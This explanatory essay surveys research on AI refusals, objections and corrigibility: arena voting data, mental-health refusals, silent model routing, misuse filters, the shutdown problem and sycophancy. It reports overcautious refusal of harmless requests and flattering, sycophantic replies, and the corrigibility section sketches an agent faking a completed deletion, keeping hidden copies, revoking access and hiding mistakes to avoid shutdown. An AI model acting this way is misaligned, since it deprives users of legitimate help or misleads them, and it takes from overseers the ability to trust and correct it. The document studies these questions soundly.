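Nearly a third of contests involving a normal answer ended in a tie, which is why even normal answers won only 36% of the time. After adjusting for the models involved and the length of their responses, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21, and an ethical disclaimer, which is a kind of warning, by only 7.

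Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse because people feel judged. That may be part of the reason, but the competing answer probably matters too. If one model says it can't look up the gold price and the other supplies a number, the voter may suspect that the number is invented. But if one model declines to write a joke and the other writes it, the voter can see that the joke was harmless, so ethical refusals could lose more often even if nobody felt judged.

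Pasch tested whether voters accepted refusals of riskier requests by running the requests through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as hate speech and instructions for crime. The tool left unflagged 70% of the requests that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were ambiguous or trivial, such as light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. This suggests that models of the time often refused harmless requests, although the tool also misses some harmful ones.

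Ethical refusals won 11% of contests when the tool had flagged the request and 7% when it had not. For requests about illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. The many ties could be because both models often refused. If so, voters' apparent tolerance for refusals of dangerous requests came partly from having no alternative.

Longer ethical refusals did better in the votes, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. But on Reddit, longer messages from moderators were associated with more resistance. Both results could be right, because a chatbot's longer refusal may contain useful information, while a moderator's longer message may only add criticism. Pasch measured the refusals' length and similarity to the request but not their tone, so the votes can't show whether this explanation is correct.

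### Training a chatbot on votes

A vote records which of two answers the person who asked preferred at that moment, not whether the answer was true or what happened to anyone else. Someone who wants a convincing scam email will vote for the model that writes one, and the people who later receive it don't get to vote.

This is a problem for a developer who uses votes to train a chatbot. Under the earlier rule for filters, the threshold for blocking was *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the harm of a wrongful block and *H* is the harm of letting a bad request through. Votes reflect *C*, because people mark down a chatbot that refuses them, but they leave out any part of *H* that falls on strangers. If all of *H* falls on strangers and the developer counts only votes, *H* is treated as zero and the threshold becomes 100%, so under the rule the chatbot should never refuse.

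Pasch's figures suggest that this could happen in practice. Even on requests about illegal activity, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won. Some of the winning answers may have been cautious and of no use to a criminal, so a vote against a refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the voter preferred a dangerous answer. But the votes alone don't show which answers were dangerous. Developers could still learn from the votes when other evidence shows that a request was harmless, because a refusal should lose in those cases.

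Visitors to Chatbot Arena also differ from ordinary chatbot users. Many are presumably there to compare models, and some may type provocative requests to see which model complies. If one model refuses, they can read the other's answer without extra effort, whereas an ordinary user has to look for an answer elsewhere.

Some users go elsewhere. Using votes from the same site, Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers than open-source ones but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. According to their model, requiring every developer to follow the same refusal policy could increase the proprietary models' market share. A refusal by one company therefore prevents less harm than it appears to, since a determined user can try a more permissive model, reword the request or invent an innocent purpose. The user may still get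 a worse answer, which is some protection if the request was dangerous.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

A vote covers one exchange, but people who have confided in a chatbot for months may experience a refusal as a change in a relationship. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. From the interviews, they divided the experience into five phases: what people expect beforehand, what triggers the refusal, how the chatbot words it, where it sends them for help, and what they do afterwards.

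In the survey, participants rated the effect of refusals in documented cases from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. Both groups together expected the effect to be slightly harmful in the first hours (3.49) and neutral in the long term (4.07). These ratings are surprisingly mild given that the cases came from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. The gap between users and professionals could be due to chance, since there were only 53 participants and they disagreed widely. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves.

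Several of the users interviewed came to expect loyalty from their chatbots. One had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and was furious when his own would not discuss something. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot refused to help him in an online argument, although he knew it was a machine. Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal, much as a therapist tells new patients which disclosures would oblige her to act.

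The refusals users described often began with a misunderstanding. One woman was thinking about the ritual uses of a prayer, and the chatbot told her that it could not break curses for her. A man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side, and began to wonder what would happen to the things he had told it. An unnecessary refusal can therefore make someone less willing to disclose a real crisis later.

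Users suggested that the chatbot ask what they meant before refusing. Professionals described asking suicidal patients whether they have a plan, the means to carry it out and a history of attempts, and becoming more concerned with each yes. Asking makes more sense when the user is the one at risk than when a stranger is, because a person seeking support has less reason to lie than a scammer does. However, some people in crisis hide their distress because they fear the police will come.

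In the earlier experiments on wording, participants preferred a chatbot that steered them to another topic over one that simply declined, but people in the interviews disagreed. One woman found flat refusals shaming but still preferred them because she could tell what had happened. She thought redirections were "camouflaged" and spoiled the voice she relied on. Participants in an experiment see too few redirections to learn to recognise them, so people may like a style in a single session but come to dislike it with regular use.

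The same woman liked how Replika, a companion chatbot, apologised that it was "still learning" to discuss a topic. This fits Pasch's finding that voters punished technical refusals less than ethical ones. But if the company has decided that the chatbot should avoid the topic, blaming its inexperience is misleading, and users may feel deceived when they find out.

Ethical refusals could also be less preachy. In *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed how chatbots word their refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals usually opened with an apology, then moralised by telling the user what was "important" and "not appropriate". Li and colleagues' later comparison suggests that the newest models have largely dropped the apology but kept the moral reason. Zappavigna didn't study how readers respond to this language, but one professional in the interviews thought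 it might lead a depressed person to conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

Most of the professionals supported sending people to human help, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take a chatbot's advice. Whether users found this helpful depended partly on what help was available to them. A man who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right. A disabled woman avoided the American crisis line because she worried about her privacy and about police coming to her home. Another man felt "infantilized" when told to see a doctor, which he already knew he could do. One professional proposed offering two services and asking the person which they would rather use, so that they at least make a choice.

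Some people accepted the refusal, some felt that nobody could help them, and one switched to Google's Gemini. A therapist who has to break a patient's confidence can try to rebuild the relationship afterwards, but the professionals saw no equivalent for chatbots. Some suggested that the chatbot should later ask whether the person had contacted anyone.

Nobody has tested these proposals on people in distress, and a study of six users is too small to show how common any reaction is. The study also couldn't measure whether refusals prevented harm, which is their purpose. Anger at the time is a poor guide to whether a refusal was right, as the man who changed his mind about ChatGPT illustrates.

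### ChatGPT's unannounced switches

A company can pass a conversation to a different model instead of having the chatbot refuse. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced on 2 September 2025 that ChatGPT would soon do this with some sensitive conversations, for example when it detected "acute distress". These conversations would go to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models take longer to work through a problem and, in OpenAI's tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

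When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August, many users demanded the older GPT-4o back, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o began to notice answers that didn't sound like it.

Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that users could not turn the switching off and that it was hard to tell when it happened. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". A user on OpenAI's forum wrote in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025) that the mobile app gave no sign of the switch. The desktop version had a small information icon that showed the model's name when the user hovered over it.

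On 28 September, in the statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's Nick Turley said that the system assessed each message separately and that each switch was temporary. The Decoder pointed out that the scope he gave, "sensitive and emotional topics", was much broader than the acute distress in the original announcement. A person can have an emotional conversation about a novel or a dead pet without being in danger.

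OpenAI had announced the system weeks earlier, but this was still silent substitution because the announcement didn't identify which of a user's messages had gone to another model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users would first have to suspect a switch.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for switching models when a user seemed distressed. A model that handles distress better may help someone who would never have chosen it, while a refusal would not have helped them. A prominent notice saying "we have changed models because you seem distressed" could feel like an accusation to someone who was only writing a sad story, but a neutral label on each answer would have mostly avoided this problem. Without a label, users who disliked an answer could not tell whether the cause was a safety decision, a change to their favourite model or a bad reply.

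The complaints can't show how often the system misjudged a conversation or how most users felt. People who had fought to keep GPT-4o were the most likely to notice a different style and object to it, while people the switch helped may never have known it happened. The article *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system* reports that many users and experts welcomed the new safety features, but others accused the company of treating adults like children.

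According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, on 3 October and began sending these conversations to it, having found that it handled distress as well as the slower model. ChatGPT would still name the active model "when asked". In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This removed the choice at the centre of the dispute but did not settle whether users should see when the company overrules them.

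### Filters that stop legitimate users

OpenAI has also tried to make its models refuse less bluntly. In September 2025 it replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", which it expected to make answers near a safety limit more helpful and transparent. In March 2026 it responded to user feedback by announcing that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats. Neither announcement includes the share of harmless requests that the models refuse, so users can't verify the improvement from them.

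Outsiders can measure refusals, but a single test soon goes out of date because companies keep changing their models and rules. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that repeats the same tests over time on more than 400 social issues. Repeated tests can reveal changes that a company hasn't announced, but not how many users those changes affect, because that depends on what people ask.

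Misuse filters are separate programs that check requests or answers for signs of, for example, hacking or weapons development, and can block them regardless of how the chatbot would have responded. A security researcher looking for flaws in her employer's network may send the same request as a criminal who has broken into it. A filter can't tell them apart by interpreting the request better, because they differ in who they are and what they have permission to do.

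More capable models make this worse. In the earlier example, letting a harmful request through did nine times as much harm as a wrongful block, so the filter blocked any request with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. If a new model could do 11 times as much damage in the wrong hands, the ratio would rise to 99 and that threshold would fall to 1%. The filter would then block many more innocent people, unless it also became better at telling them from attackers.

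Verified access can help some legitimate users blocked by filters. Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity work, for instance, lets people establish who they are and what they do instead of having to justify each request. The benefit depends on how many legitimate users sign up and how many attackers also gain access.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are malicious, and a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 5% of the rest. Now suppose a verification scheme exempts the people who send 80% of the legitimate requests, but verified people also send 5% of the malicious ones.

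| | Filter for everyone | Filter with verified access |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests stopped | 495 | 99 |
| Malicious requests stopped | 90 | 85.5 |
| Malicious requests let through | 10 | 14.5 |
| Share of stops that are right | 15% | 46% |

In this invented example, the scheme prevents 396 wrongful blocks but lets through 4.5 more malicious requests. It is worthwhile only if letting through one malicious request does less than 88 times as much harm as one wrongful block (396 ÷ 4.5). That is probably true of requests for help with a minor software flaw, but it is not true of requests for help with a biological weapon. A company might therefore verify people for some kinds of work and keep a stricter block on others.

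Under the scheme, a researcher at a large security firm can easily prove what she does, but a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a researcher in a country where the company doesn't operate may find it much harder, and would still face the filter. Others may not want to identify themselves. When American states required age checks on pornography sites, some traffic apparently moved to sites without them, and people doing legitimate security work could similarly move to a model with weaker safeguards.

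Anthropic has also delayed releasing models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. In November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that detect misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard more capable models require.

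The pause on releases is separate from a training delay that Amodei announced the same day. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that, to improve security and alignment, the company would wait at least six weeks before training its next model. The release pause has no fixed end because it depends on how quickly the classifiers improve.

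A classifier can fall short by missing attackers or by blocking too many other people, and Amodei does not specify which he means in his statement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the risk of misuse depends heavily on the safeguards developers build and how they test them, which suggests that he was more worried about missed attacks. Anthropic could have released the models with a very low threshold for blocking, but many of the people wrongly blocked would have been biologists and security researchers. Waiting keeps the new models from nearly everyone, including people who would use them to find and fix security flaws. Both they and attackers can still use the older models.

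## Systems that object and then defer

Software can object to an instruction and then follow it. Drug alerts have done a simple version of this for decades. A filter or a refusal, by contrast, takes the decision away from the user, at least until they find a workaround. Objecting and then deferring matters more for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, because an agent that disagrees with an order could do much worse than refuse it.

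### Objecting, declining and resisting

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible AI system as one that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. The system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report that they have broken. It must also preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

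A corrigible system can still disagree. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to delete a customer database to free up space.

| Behaviour | What the agent does | What the engineer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting, then complying | Points out that last night's backup failed, and deletes the database when the engineer repeats the order | Decide either way |
| Asking before acting | Finds two databases with almost the same name, and waits for the engineer to pick one | Decide either way |
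| Openly declining | States that it will not delete records that a court has ordered the company to keep | Delete them without the agent, or shut the agent down |
| Resisting correction | Reports the deletion as done but keeps a hidden copy, or revokes the engineer's access | Very little, until someone finds out |

An agent asks a question when it lacks information and objects when it has reason to think the order is a mistake. Either message is useful only if it arrives before the deletion. If the agent declines, the engineer still controls the database and the agent but cannot make the agent do this job. An open refusal comes close to a hard stop if only the agent has access to the database.

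Even if the hidden copy saved the company, the engineer could no longer believe the agent's reports, including the next time its judgment was wrong.

A corrigible system does not resist correction by the people entitled to correct it, who are not always its users. A chatbot can refuse a stranger's request for malware and still be fully corrigible, as long as it does not resist retraining by its developer.

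### Why an agent might resist

Soares and colleagues argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being shut down, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Designers could reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button, but the size of the reward is hard to get right.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and 4 for shutting down, and it expects a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. Hiding a mistake would cut that chance to 10% but reduce the value of the finished task to 9. The agent's expected score is 7 if it is honest (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) and 8.5 if it hides the mistake (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4), so it has an incentive to hide the mistake.

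If shutting down is worth 16 points, the agent has the opposite incentive. Honesty scores 13, but if misbehaving raises the chance of a shutdown to 90% at the same cost of one point, misbehaving scores 15.3. Setting the shutdown reward at exactly 10 removes both incentives in this example. But Soares and colleagues did not find a method that met all their requirements, one of which was that any new agents the system builds must also obey the button.

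The same incentives could make an agent's objections dishonest. An agent that reports a failed backup gives the engineer a true reason to reconsider, but if it exaggerates the danger because it scores better by staying on, it is manipulating the engineer, even if the message looks much the same.

### When departing from an order helps

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what people lose if a machine always obeys. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't match it. The machine starts out not knowing what the person wants and infers it from their orders. It then takes the action that it estimates is best, which may not be the one the person has just ordered. The benefit of allowing this is

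advantage = average value of what the machine does − average value of what the person ordered

Milli and colleagues proved that a machine that models a person accurately and makes the best use of their orders never does worse, on average, than a machine that always obeys. It does better unless the person's orders are always right. As the machine learns, it obeys less often, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right.

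Suppose an assistant has learned from a traveller's bookings that she values an hour of her time at £20. She orders a £60 ticket for a two-hour train, overlooking a £30 ticket for one that takes two and a half hours. Counting her time, the first train costs her £100 and the second £80, so the assistant would save her £20 by booking the second instead.

Now suppose that the cheaper train involves a change at a station without a lift, and that she uses a wheelchair and would pay £100 to avoid that change. An assistant that considers only price and time will make the same switch, leaving her £80 worse off. If it switches ten such bookings, and she had overlooked the cheaper train in seven but was avoiding the station in three, she gains £140 and loses £240. She would have been better off with an assistant that obeyed. She breaks even when one switch in five is a mistake.

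Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. A machine obeyed too little when its model left out some of the things the person cared about, and it could do worse than a machine that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations instead, the machine obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving machines too many considerations rather than too few. A phone that changes "Doyle" has much the same problem as the travel assistant, because its vocabulary leaves out something that matters to its owner.

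Milli and colleagues also tested a way for a machine to detect that its model is incomplete. The machine obeys the first ten orders while checking whether each one, taken separately, fits the model. If many don't, it keeps obeying. In simulations, machines with this check did better than those without it when the model was incomplete, and equally well when it was complete. The paper concludes that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

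The machine in their model can obey an instruction or depart from it, but it can't ask first. If the assistant tells the traveller about the cheaper train and lets her decide, she can turn down the three bad switches, as long as she reads the questions. Valuing the attention each question takes at £1, ten questions leave her £130 better off (£140 − £10).

The model also assumes that the machine and the person share the same goal, so it does not cover orders that benefit the person at a stranger's expense. Departing from such an order needs a different justification, because it doesn't serve the person better.

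A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to listen to them only about the things it is unsure of, so uncertainty may not produce the general deference that some researchers hope for. Soares and colleagues describe a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, which might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) makes a similar point with an AI that is unsure only of humans' favourite colour for paperclips, and plans to fill the universe with them anyway. In Milli and colleagues' model, the machine's reason to defer also weakens as it learns.

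### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to accept human control, but their approaches differ. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to follow a chain of command of instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which models should not pursue on their own initiative. If an instruction seems unwise, a model should therefore usually mention its concern and comply. For example, a model asked to write code with its test results filled in ahead of time should write it and note that it may be unsuitable for real use. Models should decline instructions that conflict with the Model Spec's rules.

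According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the 2024 version of the Model Spec told models to ask clarifying questions when necessary, but also "Don't try to change anyone's mind". A model can follow both defaults by giving the person a relevant fact and leaving the conclusion to them, but the defaults conflict when the person has already made a bad decision.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives Claude more room to act on its own values. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part, but it should not express disagreement through deception, sabotage or resistance to being shut down. According to the passages thezvi quotes, Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector". When it helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it is holding back. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the hidden limits Anthropic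 first built into Fable 5.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, and promises to report the differences. The rules are evidence of what the company wants, but finding out how far it succeeds would require testing the model.

A commenter in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because they worry that a model with its own long-term goals could more easily conclude that it should subvert human control for the greater good. Nayebi (2026) makes a related case for corrigibility as a safety target, because it avoids the need to specify all human values. The opposing argument is that if someone at the top of the chain of command wants to do harm, a model that has learned only to obey will help, whereas one that can openly decline might at least slow them down.

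### How harshly a robot should refuse

Robotics researchers began testing objections well before chatbots were common. Briggs and Scheutz found in 2014 that a humanoid robot could put some people off a task by protesting and appearing distressed. A follow-up, *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014), compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human. Its initial results showed no significant difference in how people responded to the robots' protests. That is somewhat reassuring, because a protest that worked only when the robot looked human would be affecting people through sympathy alone. But a display of distress is still an odd kind of argument, since it pressures the person without giving them any information about whether the order is wrong.

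Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, tested how harsh an objection should be. They showed 58 Americans videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other either asked the robot for a hint or told it to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responded with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

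Participants thought the rebuke was much too harsh for the student who wanted a hint, and liked the robot less afterwards. For the request to look in a wallet, they found the rebuke about right and the question too polite, but the question did not noticeably reduce how much they liked the robot. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a robot should match its harshness to the seriousness of the request and err towards mildness if in doubt. This seems sensible for likeability, but they did not measure whether a mild question stops people from looking in the wallet.

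Jackson and Williams (2020) warn in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* that a robot that automatically asks for clarification can give the wrong impression of its morals. A robot that asked "Which wallet?" would seem willing to search one. Earlier research found that such questions can weaken people's sense that the act is wrong. In the Battleship experiment, neither response changed how acceptable people thought it would be for the robot to comply, probably because both expressed disapproval. An agent that asks before acting should therefore make clear whether it will go ahead once it has the answer.

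*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, by Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a person told a robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto someone who was asleep. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. The robot was bad at such movements, so it had a practical reason to refuse as well as a moral one. The 97 participants each watched three of these requests and picked the best of four refusals every time.

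| Reason the robot gave | Times participants preferred it (of 291) |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral and practical reasons | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| Practical reason only | 13 |

Participants wanted a moral reason in 89% of cases, and it made no difference whether the cup held coffee or was empty. Some thought that mentioning the robot's poor aim would weaken the message, but others thought it would discourage the person from asking again.

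This is almost the opposite of the Chatbot Arena result, where ethical refusals did worse than technical ones. But in the robot experiments, bystanders judged somebody else's obviously bad request, while Arena voters judged refusals of their own requests. People may approve of moral objections in general and still resent one aimed at them, especially if they think they have done nothing wrong. A company that tests its refusals on bystanders is likely to make them too moralising for the people who receive them.

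### Why people prefer an assistant that agrees

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did, on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

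The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute like those on Reddit and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight exchanges. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to the critical one. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

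In the imagined disputes, the agreeable reply probably served people worse, because independent readers had judged those people to be at fault. The real conflicts are less certain. The chatbot was given only one side's account, and if some participants were right, as they may have been, the critical chatbot misled them. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral answers as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory.

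A machine-like reply shifted people's views of the dispute as much as a warm one did. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much. Participants often mistakenly described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair", which left them no reason to seek a second opinion.

People also often choose an AI that agrees with them when they can compare it with the alternatives. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than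 the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so many seem to have cared more about the conversation than the advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

A less sycophantic chatbot may not always lose its users' approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with versions designed to be objective or to flatter to different degrees. On five-point scales, the ordinary assistant scored 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, about the same as the flattering versions, so a developer could apparently leave out the extra flattery without losing approval. But the objective version scored lower, at 3.76 and 3.73, and the ordinary assistant may already have been quite agreeable, as the models that Cheng and colleagues tested were.

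The friend or relative who might have got an apology gave no rating, so training a chatbot on users' ratings could remove good objections as well as justified refusals.

### Which objections are worth making

The Conversation's *Why robots need to be able to say no* lists situations in which a robot should not simply obey. A forgetful owner tells a care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer. A preschooler orders a daycare robot to throw a ball out of the window. A student tells a robot tutor to do all her homework.

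Objecting makes the most sense with the clothes. The robot has information that its owner has forgotten, the owner will probably be glad to hear it, and a short reminder takes almost no time. The robot should decline to throw the ball, rather than object and then throw it, because the ball might hit someone outside and a small child shouldn't have the final say about that.

The homework case is harder. A tutor that does all the work defeats its purpose, and a school may have forbidden it from doing so. But an adult who asks an assistant to write a tedious report may have reasonably decided that the practice isn't worth their time. If the assistant objects, it puts its view of what is good for them above their own, which is what people usually mean by paternalism. One remark might still be useful, but repeating it after the person has answered adds no information.

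People also stop reading objections that appear too often, as has happened with hospital alerts. Suppose an agent deletes files or databases 1,000 times a month and one of those deletions is a mistake. If it asks for confirmation every time, 999 of its questions will be pointless, and the engineer may start approving them unread. If it asks only when it finds something odd, such as a failed backup, it might ask ten times a month and cover 80% of the mistakes. An engineer who reads 90% of those ten questions will catch 72% of the mistakes, while one who reads 20% of the thousand will catch only 20%. The agent that asks less often would therefore prevent more mistakes, even though it never asks about a fifth of them.
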